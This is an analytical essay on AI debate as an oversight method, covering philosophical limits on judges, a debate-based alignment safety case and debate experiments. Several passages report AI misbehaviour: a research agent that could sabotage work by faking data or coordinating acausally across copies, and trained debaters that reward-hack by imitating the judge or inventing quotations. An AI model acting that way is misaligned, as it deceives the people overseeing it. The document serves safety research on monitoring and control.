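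In *On Knockdown Arguments* (2015), a reply to Ballantyne, the philosopher John Keller objects that an argument can be decisive outside philosophy and beg the question inside it. If Alice and Bob disagree in a debate about Peterson's age, the judge can look up his birth certificate. If they disagree about whether the world is five minutes old, Bob will say that the certificate came into existence with everything else, so the judge cannot use it to refute him. The claim about Peterson has not changed, but it has become an uncheckable leaf because Bob may now dispute the method of checking. Developers could forbid such challenges, and they should for historical questions, but in philosophy the forbidden challenge may be what the debate is about.

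### A debate with no last move

All these debates end, but a debate has no last move if there is always a further reply. Wei Dai, who writes about AI and philosophy, compares philosophy in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* to an endless game of debate, in which people keep proposing ideas, counterarguments and counter-counterarguments while trying to judge the answers they have so far.

An endless branch undermines a different part of the 2018 theorem than an uncheckable leaf does. The proof starts from the judge's verdict at the end of a branch, which is unreliable if the leaf can't be checked and missing if the branch never ends. Even a judge who could decide every claim correctly would not supply the missing verdict, because the game would never reach the point where the judge rules.

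How much this weakens the guarantee depends on what "endless" means. Dai suggests that there may be no fixed number of rounds that settles every philosophical problem. That alone is compatible with the theorem, which already lets the number of statements grow with the length of the question.

In his other, more damaging comparison, Dai likens philosophy to a machine that can go back and change its output. The machine solves a problem if it changes its output only finitely many times and its final answer is right, even if it never halts.

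Such a machine can find out whether any computer program will ever stop. It writes "never stops", runs the program, and changes its answer if the program stops. It changes its answer at most once and always ends up right. But while the program is running, an observer cannot generally tell whether "never stops" is final. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no ordinary algorithm can answer this question for every program. The problem is therefore outside PSPACE, and debates of polynomial length cannot decide it for every program.

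Developers would still have to stop a philosophical debate at some point, perhaps after ten more exchanges had left the judge's answer unchanged. The verdict would then depend on the claim that no later argument would change it, which the judge could not check. Similarly, in the example of the running program, the claim that it never stops could be false even after a million steps, because the program might stop at the next one.

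Dai points out that some philosophical problems have occupied people for hundreds or thousands of years without a final solution. This does not prove that philosophy works this way, because very slow progress towards an end would look the same. Some replies also don't deserve an answer. An audience can stop changing its mind while the debaters are still talking, and van Inwagen could count that as a conversion.

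The essay also casts doubt on using a fixed judge. Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three activities: proposing arguments, evaluating them, and changing how one does both in response to past arguments. Developers might train a model to imitate the evaluation and then search for the arguments it rates highest, which is close to how debate uses a model as judge. Dai fears that leaving out the other two activities could lead to disaster, especially in the long run. Those two are hard to imitate because there are few examples of people having new philosophical ideas and nobody can observe what changes in a person's mind.

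The theorem requires a judge who always gives the same verdict on the same exchange. Philosophers who read Gettier in 1963 learned to look for cases of lucky true belief, and probably judged later definitions of knowledge differently than they would have before. A model trained on verdicts from before 1963 would not have reflected this change. It might have approved definitions that philosophers would soon reject, and a debater playing perfectly would have exploited this.

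### Agnostics or philosophers as judges

Neutral judges have no favourite answer to protect, but they are hard to find. Van Inwagen says that most of the real agnostics he has talked to think it fairly improbable that God exists. Many people who are neutral about free will have never thought about it and may struggle to follow a debate. Those who have studied the subject and are still undecided may demand more than any argument can provide.

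Trained philosophers can follow the debate, but most have already taken sides, and the choice of philosophers can determine the result. Hanna reports that in the 2009 survey, 72.8 percent of the faculty surveyed accepted or leaned towards atheism, while 72.3 percent of the specialists in philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards theism. If judges voted for the views they already held, a large panel of philosophers in general would find for Atheist and a large panel of specialists would find for Theist. The specialists know the arguments best, but most of them may be theists because theists are more likely to enter the field, rather than because of what they learned in it.

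Philosophers might avoid this problem by grading how well an AI system reasons instead of which conclusion it reaches. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog suggests this in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a personal guest post for the research organisation Forethought. Philosophers would grade AI systems for philosophical skill, and developers would use the grades to improve the systems. The improved systems would grade the next generation, which would grade the one after that. The plan depends on graders being able to recognise philosophy that is better than their own, as many philosophers can see that Parfit's work is excellent without being able to match it.

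That assumption has to hold at every step. If each generation independently had a 95 percent chance of telling real improvement from a convincing imitation, the first ten would all succeed only about 60 percent of the time. A mistake at one step could also affect every later one, because the resulting systems would become the graders.

Bentham's Bulldog admits that skill may not lead to truth. The ideal follower of Kant might reason just as well as the ideal utilitarian, and the ladder could then lead to several incompatible views. He suggests training several lines of AI systems and trusting them where they converge. Convergence would be better evidence if the lines had learned from different sources, since systems trained on the same human writing could agree because they share its errors.

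Grades for skill would also not settle how a debate judge should rule on a leaf. If Alice and Bob argue equally well for and against the claim that the dead have interests, they deserve the same grade, but the judge must still accept or reject the claim. The grades could help in choosing whom to ask, or in exposing a fallacy in the steps leading to the leaf.

The post credits Carl Shulman with another way of choosing a judge. Developers would build several highly capable AI systems that differ in how they form beliefs, such as in how much weight they give to intuitions or to simplicity. They would test the systems on questions with checkable answers, in mathematics, science and forecasting, and then trust the most accurate ones on philosophy. This gives the judge a track record, which neither the agnostics nor the philosophers have on disputed moral claims. But being right about moral claims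 may depend on starting with the right moral intuitions, and two systems could forecast equally well while having opposite intuitions about what people owe the dead.

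## The UK AI Security Institute's safety case and the dispute over philosophy

Developers still have to show that their judge is good enough, however they choose it. In May 2025, Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving sketched such an argument in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research for an AI company inside an offline datacentre. The developers send in a question, and the agent works for perhaps twelve hours, replacing one or two weeks of human labour, then returns something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. One danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking data.

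The safety case rests on four claims: that training has taught the agent to play debate well, that an agent that plays well gives mostly correct answers, that this remains true while the company uses the agent, and that the company can tolerate the few remaining wrong answers. The judge's verdicts at the leaves matter most for the second claim.

### A computation too expensive to run

Developers want debate for questions that have no answer key, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary computation called M. M constructs every possible way of breaking the question down into subclaims, follows each subclaim to the maximum depth, and has a human, or a model simulating one, judge every leaf. For the formula with eight leaves, M would fill in the whole table. But if a research question had ten ways to break down each claim, with ten subclaims in each, five levels would produce ten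 billion leaves. A judge who spent one minute on each would need about 19,000 years.

The claim that good play gives correct answers then becomes two claims. The first is that debate gives the same answers as M, apart from small disturbances. The second is that M's answers, even with such disturbances, are true for most questions. Theorems about debate, including the one for prover-estimator debate, help support only the first claim. Buhl and colleagues put forward the second as a hypothesis.

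That hypothesis may fail when a leaf cannot be checked, because a perfect debate would reproduce any systematic errors in M. In a forum comment, Irving gave automated safety research as an example. He wrote that many organisations plan to supervise such research with methods like debate, and that people love to be optimistic that a new safety scheme might work. A judge with this optimism could approve a bad scheme even after seeing every argument about it.

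Buhl and colleagues list three things that could make M's answers false. Breaking claims down may be the wrong way to find truths that researchers know only from long experience, such as, perhaps, which research project is promising. It may also let a debater shift the meaning of a word between subclaims, as in the iceberg debate, and prover-estimator debate has no cross-examination to prevent this. Finally, M may be unstable, so a small disturbance could change its answer. Buhl and colleagues were not sure how to show that M is stable, and left the space for that evidence blank in their diagram.

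The remaining problem is bad human input. Both people and the model that simulates them must have limited systematic error. Developers could measure people's systematic error in trial debates on mathematical questions with known answers, but people who judge mathematics well may judge other subjects badly. Where no answers are known, developers could check whether the judgements look reasonable or show familiar biases, but this would miss any bias nobody has noticed yet. It is also unclear how low the error would have to be. Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be one of the most challenging parts of the safety case.

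Buhl and colleagues make the task easier by limiting the agent to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research, such as how a program that operates a computer should store context. They exclude questions that involve "(some notion of) value judgements", and they expect moral and emotional bias to be less common in this field, though people will still reason badly at times.

The exclusion clearly covers promises to the dead, but its boundary is less clear. Developers would ask, among other things, whether the agent's paper is informative relative to the original question. To answer that, a judge has to decide what is worth knowing.

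As a further safeguard, the developers would debate the finished paper several times and use it only if it passed every time. This would not catch an error that all the judges share.

### Letting Bob overrule the judge

Irving proposed a partial remedy for systematic error in the same month. He assumed that people are wrong about at most a fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which ones. (This ε measures the judge's mistakes, unlike the ε in the stability condition of prover-estimator debate.) Under the new rule, Bob marks certain questions before the debate begins. These can make up at most a fraction ε of all questions, weighted by how often each comes up. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any other.

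The rule protects against a false claim because, if Alice's claim were false, Bob could mark exactly the questions that the judge gets wrong and supply the right answers. Every leaf would then have its true value, and Bob would win with optimal play, as in the 2018 theorem. So if Alice wins whatever Bob marks, her claim is true.

Bob can also misuse the rule by overruling correct answers. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice therefore wins exactly when her claim has an argument that survives errors on any fraction ε of the questions. She knows Bob's marks before she starts and can choose an argument that avoids them, so Bob has to block every argument she might use.

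The table below shows this for a world with only 10,000 questions, all equally common. In that world, Bob has ten marks if ε is 0.1 percent and 100 if it is 1 percent.

| Support for Alice's true claim | Answers Bob must overrule | Winner with 10 marks | Winner with 100 marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One argument with five necessary premises | 1 | Bob | Bob |
| A majority vote over 99 papers, 66 in favour | 17 | Alice | Bob |
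| Twenty arguments, each with five necessary premises of its own | 20 | Alice | Bob |
| A majority vote over 999 papers, 666 in favour | 167 | Alice | Alice |

In Li and colleagues' terms, Bob wins when he has enough marks to cover a sensitive block. A single deductive argument in ethics therefore fails at once, no matter how good its premises are.

Irving is less sure what happens when the debaters have limited computing power. Bob could then mark only sets of questions that he can describe efficiently. He could briefly describe a bias such as "judges are too optimistic about new safety schemes", but there might be no short description of a thousand errors with no common pattern. Irving's tentative intuition is that the protocol would still give a meaningful guarantee.

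In a comment on the proposal, Roger Dearnaley called for a much more complex theory of human error. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or stressed, and their error rate also depends on their skills and the difficulty of the task. Flattery and other manipulation can push their mistakes in a predictable direction. This is a problem for any single value of ε, because debaters who want to win have a reason to create the conditions that cause errors. A rate measured with calm judges and ordinary questions might be far too low for judges in a real debate.

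### Which questions count

The fraction ε has no meaning without a stated frequency for each question. Irving distinguishes two distributions that can be very different: the natural distribution, which is the mix of questions people normally receive, and the induced distribution, which is the mix trained debaters bring to the judge.

Suppose people always get strange thought experiments wrong and everything else right. If 0.5 percent of the questions they normally receive are strange thought experiments, their error rate is 0.5 percent. But debaters might learn to end 80 percent of debates on these thought experiments, and the judge would then be wrong at 80 percent of the leaves.

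Developers can find out the induced distribution by watching the trained debaters, but they may not know the natural one. Whichever they use, they are still assuming that people are wrong about at most a fraction ε of it.

The choice of distribution strongly affects debates about philosophy. If developers use the natural distribution and set ε at 1 percent, Bob can mark every strange thought experiment using only half of his allowance. Alice could then never win a debate that depends on one, whichever side she took. If they use the induced distribution, Bob can mark only a small share of the thought experiments. But the assumption then means that people are right about nearly all of them, and in this example they are wrong about every one.

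The natural distribution therefore gives the safer result. When Alice fails to win either side, the developers at least learn that their evidence about human judgement does not extend to the question.

### A snapshot of Bob

Bob's choice of marks is too large to write down. If questions can be 100 bits long, a complete list would need more than 10^30 entries. Irving solves this with a version of cross-examination. Once Bob has seen the question for debate, the developers save a copy of him, called Cliff, and anyone can ask Cliff whether he would reject a particular leaf question. They reset Cliff to this saved state after each reply, so he does not know what has happened in the debate or which questions he has already rejected.

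Without the snapshot, Bob could accept the judge's view of the dead in one branch and overrule it in another, whenever it suited him, and nobody could tell how many questions he was rejecting. Cliff has to treat the question the same way wherever it arises.

The developers check that Cliff rejects no more than the allowed share of questions by asking him about questions drawn at random from the chosen distribution. With a 1 percent limit and 1,000 questions, they should see about ten rejections at most. A Cliff who rejected 5 percent would produce about 50. The debate then goes ahead, and Bob may set the answer to any question Cliff rejects.

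This requires Cliff to have a good plan in advance for every branch the debate might take. Irving suggests that developers might construct Cliff gradually as the debate moves down the tree, but Irving does not know how. Developers cannot simply give each branch its own share of the allowance, because different parts of the tree can raise overlapping questions.

### Can anyone measure ε?

Replying to Irving's proposal, Wei Dai, whose essay compares philosophy to an endless debate, asked how anyone would decide what ε should be. Irving had written that assumptions about people should be verifiable by experiment. But an experiment would have to compare people's answers with correct ones, and there is no source of correct answers for many of the questions that matter.

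Dai also doubted that many arguments would survive Bob's objections, and gave an analogy in which the judge is not a human but an oracle that always knows whether a computer program will stop. Alice and Bob debate whether a particular program, T, stops, and all programs count as equally common. The answers that bear on T are a tiny fraction of all the oracle's answers, so Bob can overrule every one of them. Alice therefore loses, even though the oracle is never wrong, unless she can prove her claim about T without it.

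Dai asked whether Bob chooses his marks after seeing the question. Irving's reply did not address this, but in the published protocol the question comes before the snapshot of Bob. The analogy therefore applies, which means the table with 10,000 questions is much too favorable to Alice. With a trillion equally common questions and an ε of 0.1 percent, Bob would have a billion marks, more than enough to defeat every argument in the table.

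To survive, Alice would need to rely on questions that come up very often or on an enormous number of rarer ones. Some everyday factual claims might meet this condition, but the claim about promises to the dead would not, because it depends on a few questions that people seldom ask.

If Bob had to choose his marks before he knew the question, he could not target T. But the protection would be weaker, because he might use up his allowed marks on questions that come up in many debates and leave uncorrected the one error that decides this debate.

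Irving gave two answers when asked how to set ε. Developers can sometimes get more accurate judgements by spending more, for instance on teams of experts with plenty of time. If they also know how common each question is, which he concedes is hard, they can estimate ε from the difference between these judgements and the ordinary ones. Suppose individual judges answer 500 randomly chosen questions, expert teams then spend a week on each, and the answers differ in 15 cases. If the teams are always right, the judges' error rate is about 3 percent.

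This works when extra effort brings people closer to the truth. A team of engineers that spends a week on a bug can check its answer by running the program, but a team of philosophers that spends a week on Addition or Quality, two of the four conflicting claims about populations, may only get better at defending the view it started with. Any mistake the teams share with the individual judges would not count as an error.

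Irving's other answer was for developers to raise ε until the system stopped making progress on its task, and then lower it a little. He said this "isn't amazing", but he expects developers to set several safety parameters this way. This method gives them as much protection as the task allows, which may be less than they need. It also requires them to notice when progress stops. In software research they would see fewer working programs, but this would be harder to notice in philosophy because philosophers disagree about what counts as progress.

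### Judges on unfamiliar ground

Dai had raised a broader worry in the comments on the safety case, which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also published as a forum post. Debaters might lead the judge to questions unlike any that people have considered before. Dai thinks people generally deal with such questions through philosophy, but very slowly. A judge facing such a question might give a confused answer, need a long time to think, or fall for an input that works like a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets an AI model to ignore its rules.

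One person replied that the developers would keep the questions similar during use and could continue to train the simulated judges. Dai answered that the trouble could begin during the debaters' training.

Irving broadly agreed with the concern. He hoped for protocols that report uncertainty when debaters' questions differ too much from those on which people are reliable. He also suggested formalising part of a subject by replacing some human judgements with precise rules. People would check the rules on familiar questions, and the system would then need fewer human answers on unfamiliar ones. He acknowledged that this requires some formal understanding of the philosophical parts of the subject, "which may be rough".

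Dai replied that nobody can quickly become confident that such rules are right. Several formal solutions to philosophical problems had looked good at first but turned out to have flaws. Dai gave decision theory, the study of rules for rational choice, as one example.

### What a debate about Newcomb's problem would settle

In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor puts two boxes in front of someone. A transparent box contains $1,000. A closed box contains $1 million if the predictor expected the person to take only that box, and nothing if it expected them to take both. The predictor has already filled the boxes and left when the person chooses. Decision theorists disagree about whether the person should take only the closed box or both.

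Suppose the predictor is right 99 percent of the time. People who take only the closed box receive $990,000 on average, while people who take both receive $11,000. That seems to favour taking one box. But the person's choice cannot change what is already in the closed box, and whatever it contains, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more.

Under causal decision theory, people should choose the act with the best effects, which in Newcomb's problem means taking both boxes. Under evidential decision theory, they should choose the act with the best expected outcome given that they choose it, which means taking only one. Philosophers have defended both theories for decades.

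In an AI debate, Alice might defend taking both boxes with these subclaims:

- The predictor has already filled the boxes.
- The person's choice has no effect on their contents.
- Whatever the contents are, two boxes hold $1,000 more than one.
- If an act gives a better result whatever the contents are, and has no effect on them, it is the rational choice.

The first two subclaims are part of the story, and the judge can confirm the third by subtraction, so Bob will dispute the principle about rational choice. If Alice instead defends taking one box, Bob will dispute the principle that a rational person chooses the act whose expected payoff, given that they choose it, is highest. The judge can calculate each payoff exactly and still not know which principle to accept.

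As in the debate about populations, more computing power would not help either debater.

### Philosophy that depends on the path

Dai argued in the thread under the UK AISI post that human philosophy is path-dependent, in that people tend to accept wrong ideas and are then hard to talk out of them. Dai gave the split between the analytic and continental traditions of Western philosophy as an example, and added that even within the analytic tradition, philosophers hold opposite views with great confidence and rarely change their minds. Dai hoped that people can still make progress together if left to themselves, but thought the process was probably too fragile to withstand much outside pressure from systems that optimise for a result.

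A judge of Newcomb's problem might be influenced in this way. If the judge first hears that the boxes' contents are already fixed, they may adopt the causal principle and then regard the million dollars as a prize for irrational people. If they first hear the average winnings, they may instead adopt the evidential principle and regard the extra $1,000 as a poor reason to give up a million. Debaters who knew this about their judges would compete over the order of the arguments.

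Path dependence would also undermine the definition of M. The human oracle in Irving's model receives only the question, not what the person heard earlier. If earlier discussion affects the answer, "ask a judge about every leaf" does not describe a single computation, because the result could depend on the order of the questions. Developers could use a new judge for each leaf, but none of those judges would have had the long reflection that philosophy seems to require.

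The evidence for Dai's view is suggestive at best. Lasting disagreement fits path dependence, but it would also arise if the questions were very hard or had no true answers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study supports Dai more directly, because it found that the order of cases affected professional philosophers' judgements. But it covered only single judgements and does not show that whole careers or traditions depend on the order in which people meet arguments. Nobody has tested how philosophers respond to an AI system trained to change their minds.

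### Knowing where a theory stops working

A defender of the institute's approach, apparently Irving, was more optimistic about imperfect theories. He argued that Newtonian physics is wrong but has lasted because it works across a wide range of cases, and that decision theory is also useful within some range.

Dai asked what would happen if developers built an AI based on debate and used Newtonian physics instead of human judgement to settle every physics question. The results could be disastrous, especially if adversaries were present, because Newton's theory gives definite but wrong answers about particles near the speed of light.

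The defender answered with an example involving two theories, A and B. Theory A works up to some limit, and theory B works beyond it. The AI systems have discovered theory B, but debate cannot convince people of it. But people know the range of conditions, such as energies and distances, over which they have tested theory A. Debaters should find it easier to show that a question falls outside this range than to establish theory B. The debate could then end with the finding that theory A does not resolve the question, and the system would withhold an answer.

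This would work fairly well for Newcomb's problem. In an ordinary decision, such as whether to take an umbrella, causal and evidential decision theory agree, because taking an umbrella gives the person no new evidence of rain. Theory A could be the advice that the two theories share in such cases. If Alice applied it to the two boxes, Bob could point out that someone has predicted the choice, and that the two theories disagree when this happens. The judge only has to notice the predictor, which is explicit in the story.

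The success depends on knowing that a predictor matters. Philosophers know this because Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. A judge in 1960 might have approved a general rule of choice without realising that predictors cause problems for it.

Physicists saw signs that Newton's theory was failing long before they had relativity or quantum mechanics, and the defender thought philosophy was now in a similar position. Philosophers know of specific games in which the older decision theories fail, and they have proposed several replacements, none of them clearly the best. A follow-up comment, apparently by Dai, objected that decision theory is far more confusing than this.

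Another difference is that physicists can state the energies at which experiments have confirmed a theory. Philosophers can list the cases in which a theory agrees with their intuitions, but this agreement confirms the theory only if the intuitions are sound. In ethics, "outside the tested range" might then mean only "in a case where people disagree". A judge would recognise Newcomb's problem as such a case, but might see no need for caution about a moral claim that everyone around them accepts and later generations reject.

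Withholding an answer also prevents people from using what the AI systems know about theory B. The defender calls this a capability cap. He thinks people may be able to manage without that knowledge, but accepts that the cap would be fatal if they could succeed only by using theory B, for example in a contest between several AI systems.

Newcomb-like choices may arise in such contests, and even in the datacentre. Buhl and colleagues' argument depends on separate runs of the agent being unable to coordinate their sabotage. They note that copies of one system might coordinate "acausally", meaning without communicating, because each copy can treat its own choice as evidence of what the others will choose. An agent that reasoned evidentially might coordinate this way, but one that reasoned causally would see no reason to. The developers would then have to decide which kind of reasoning to expect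 or encourage, even if no debate could establish which kind is rational.

The claim that the company can tolerate a few wrong answers is also hard to apply to this kind of decision. The sketch covers settings where it takes many bad actions to cause an unacceptable outcome. A wrong answer about how to store context wastes some time, but a wrong rule of choice could affect everything an AI system did once developers had built it in.

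### Is there a truth to find?

Another participant in the UK AISI thread strongly disagreed that debate will be hard because philosophy is hard. The comment distinguishes two kinds of question. The first kind has a true answer that takes a lot of computation to find. Such questions can be a problem for debate, but they exist in every subject and will probably cause trouble in technical work sooner than in philosophy, so solutions should work in any subject.

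This commenter thinks that other questions, including those in ethics and decision theory, have no true answer, and that people have to weigh their intuitions against each other and discover what they want. The commenter accepts that choosing the wrong way to deliberate could waste most of the value of the future. But that danger would exist even if debate worked perfectly, so it is a separate problem from making debate work.

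If this is right, it supports the decision to leave value judgements out of the safety case. In Newcomb's problem, a debate could establish the average winnings under any description of the predictor. The people deliberating would decide whether to call the richer person or the causal reasoner "rational". In that case, developers should not reward Alice for winning a debate over that question, since neither answer is true and the reward would teach her only to persuade.

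The division into two groups leaves out a possible third kind of question, one with a true answer that nobody knows how to compute with any amount of computing power. Philosophers who think there are facts about rationality or morality believe their questions are of this kind. An experiment or a working program often eventually settles a technical question, so difficulties in technical work would not necessarily reveal how debate fails on questions of the third kind.

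Someone also has to decide which questions have true answers. Whether "take one box" can be true is itself a philosophical question, and people who disagree about it would use different procedures for Newcomb's problem. If a judge wrongly thought there was a truth to find, the victory they awarded would mean nothing. The opposite mistake would let people choose an answer that might be wrong. The developers could avoid both errors by asking only for the conditional result that the causal principle favours taking two boxes and the evidential principle favours taking one.

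The separation also doesn't protect deliberation from the debaters. AI systems that people use to explore their values may influence the outcome, as Dai feared, whether or not there is a true answer. For example, a system that always presented the causal argument first could increase support for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem without saying anything false.

### Judgement that survives the division of labour

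Limiting debate to technical research does not remove the need for judgement. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that the subtasks of fuzzy research still need judgement, and that simple aggregation fails when the evidence is correlated.

Debaters arguing over whether a new AI model is safe enough to release might divide the question into whether the tests covered the dangerous kinds of behaviour, whether the model behaves the same way outside tests, and whether the remaining risk is small. A computer can report the test scores, but somebody has to judge whether the tests resembled real use closely enough. Dividing that question again would produce claims about which differences from real use matter, and these need judgement too.

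Suppose the developers run ten tests, each of which misses a dangerous fault 10 percent of the time. If the tests are independent, all ten will miss it about once in ten billion cases. But if they all rely on the same false assumption about how the model behaves, all ten may miss it one time in ten. A rule that counted passed tests would treat both situations the same.

Irving's protocol would help if the judge had to rule on the shared assumption, because Bob could defeat the argument by overruling that one answer. But if Alice presented the ten results as separate pieces of evidence, someone would first have to notice the assumption they shared.

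## Experiments with judges who could not check the answer

To test whether debate leads judges to the truth, researchers need questions whose answers they know but the judges don't. Many experiments use QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long passages, mostly stories. The debaters can read the passage, but the judge cannot. Each debater argues for a different answer, often using quotations that software has checked against the text. The researchers then compare the judge's choice with an answer key. The usual baseline is consultancy, in which a single AI system argues unopposed for one answer.

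Early results were mixed, as Kenton, Janzer and colleagues recount in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not significantly help people answer questions. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate worked with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong models helped weaker judges. That same year, Kenton and colleagues found smaller and less consistent gains on tasks where no text was hidden from the judge.

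Hiding the story from the judge only partly tests what happens when a debate's last claim cannot be checked, because the debaters can supply the evidence the judge lacks, as they could with the unseen coin flip. A debate about why a character left home might end on the claim that a certain sentence appears in the story, which a verified quotation settles. The judge still has to interpret the sentence, but a dishonest debater can't invent it. In a debate about promises to the dead, the debaters could quote everything anyone has written on the subject and the judge might still be unable to decide the premise.

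Debate's advantage over consultancy also shrinks when the judge can read the story. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) take this as a sign that some of the gains came from finding evidence for the judge rather than from better checking.

### Judges who can see the whole problem

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal therefore hid only the correct answer. In their experiments, a strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. A second copy of that model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers used 976 programming problems, 120 puzzles and five pairs of stronger and weaker models, and scored the verdicts using program tests and the puzzles' official solutions. In the baseline, the solver argued without a critic.

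The score measured how well the judges recognised both right and wrong solutions, on a scale from 0 to 100. The critic raised it by 14 to 16 points in three of the five pairs, although one of these gains fell to 7 points when the judge received simpler instructions. The gains came mainly from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairs, the critic made no measurable difference.

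Debate helped in the pairs where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge tested the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. In a pair where debate did not help, built on OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the judge did its own checking in 67 to 82 percent of the correct verdicts reviewed when there was no critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent when there was one.

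A judge can test an objection to a solution without being able to solve the problem. One of the judges that benefited could solve only 12.5 percent of the puzzles alone, but the critic could point to an input on which a program fails, or to a square that breaks the proposed pattern, and the judge could work through that one case. An objection to a moral premise often gives the judge no specific case to check, so the judge can only decide how far to trust the critic, as the judges in the failed pairs did.

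The experiment also provides little evidence about the debate tree. A single message from the critic produced the whole gain, and further rounds of rebuttal left 94 to 99 percent of the verdicts unchanged in the successful pairs. The judges ruled on a complete solution with a criticism attached, whereas the 2018 theorem relies on the debaters narrowing their dispute, round by round, until one small step remains.

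### What debaters learn when the judge gives the reward

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, went further and trained a model on the judge's verdicts. Such training is prone to reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit the judge's errors instead of getting better at the task. The model played both Alice, who solved competition-style mathematics problems, and Bob, who criticised her solutions. A weaker model, which stayed fixed during training, judged whether Alice's final answer was right. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

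When Alice trained without Bob, her reward kept rising while her accuracy eventually fell. She began adding comments that imitated the judge or an opponent. About 30 percent of the way through training, roughly 90 percent of her solutions contained such comments. Meanwhile, the judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With Bob, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without him, and stayed near its peak. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so adding Bob closed about 45 percent of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the higher peak, because developers without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and so cannot know when to stop training.

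Debate produced this result only after the researchers restricted Bob. In preliminary runs his criticisms grew longer, and he soon won on almost every problem because the judge was biased towards wordy arguments. The researchers then penalised him for exceeding a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. This kept the game balanced but left him less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

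Instructing Bob to be honest did not prevent this. In one version, the researchers told him to confirm correct solutions and criticise only serious flaws. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when he behaved just like a Bob instructed to attack. His reward depended on Alice losing, whether or not she was right. When the researchers also weakened the judge, by removing its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, Bob invented quotations and accused Alice of misreading the problem. Letting Alice reply brought her accuracy almost back to the level she reached with the stronger judge.

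The judge could in principle check everything in these debates, since they were about mathematics. But Alice won if her final number was right, even if her reasoning was wrong. A judge who found a false step might therefore still have to solve the problem to know who should win. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this removes some of the advantage that debate has in theory, where the judge can stop at the false step.

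In moral philosophy, developers would see Alice's reward rise but would have no accuracy figure to compare it with. They would notice if Bob started to win every debate, but they could not easily tell whether he had learned to mislead the judge or Alice's arguments were bad. They would also have to guess at a word limit.

### What judges already believe

Judges also have opinions of their own, which can matter more than the arguments. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They judged claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical masks, and could question the debaters, who cited sources. Experts had already labelled each claim true or false using journal articles.

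Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged, with a change from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. The difference between the two methods was greatest among judges with mainstream views. Consultancy led them to abandon a correct answer in 22.9 percent of sessions, compared with 8.6 percent for debate. Among sceptics, the difference in final accuracy was not statistically significant. Judges were overconfident after both methods, though less so after debate.

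Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, compared people with models as judges. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about little-known developments in science and technology. One pair concerned whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flights or only supported exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the opposing statements. The experiments involved 507 people, about half of whom began with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. The table shows the accuracy of people and of some of the models that judged without an assigned belief:

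| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | no |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | no |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | yes |

People who heard a single consultant went from 51 to 49 percent. Debate clearly did better, but its 57.6 percent is not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. These judges had little to go on except what the debaters told them, so of all the experiments with an answer key, this one perhaps comes closest to an uncheckable leaf.

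The models started with high scores, probably because many of the facts were in their training data. Carro and colleagues also ran versions in which the instructions gave each model judge a true or false general belief. Reading both sides of the debate lowered the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 judges with a false belief from 13.1 percent to 8.1 percent.

Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised their accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. The same method did not significantly improve models' accuracy, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. When three copies of one model discussed their verdicts, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8 percent of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7 percent of the time. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern. Adding judges therefore helps less when they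 are copies of one model, as expected if they share errors.

### Knowing the answer or trusting the model

Some apparent successes of AI assistance may not involve any checking of arguments. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could chat with a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. The study encouraged research on supervising stronger systems, though it did not involve debate. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the data and concluded that a simple strategy of answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer to the rest probably contributed to people's better results.

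Suppose someone knows 20 percent of the answers and, for the rest, copies a model that is right 75 percent of the time on every kind of question. Together they are right 80 percent of the time, better than either alone, although nobody has evaluated an argument. If the model improves to 99 percent, the person's knowledge adds only 0.2 percentage points. The person would also accept every mistake the model made on a question they could not answer.

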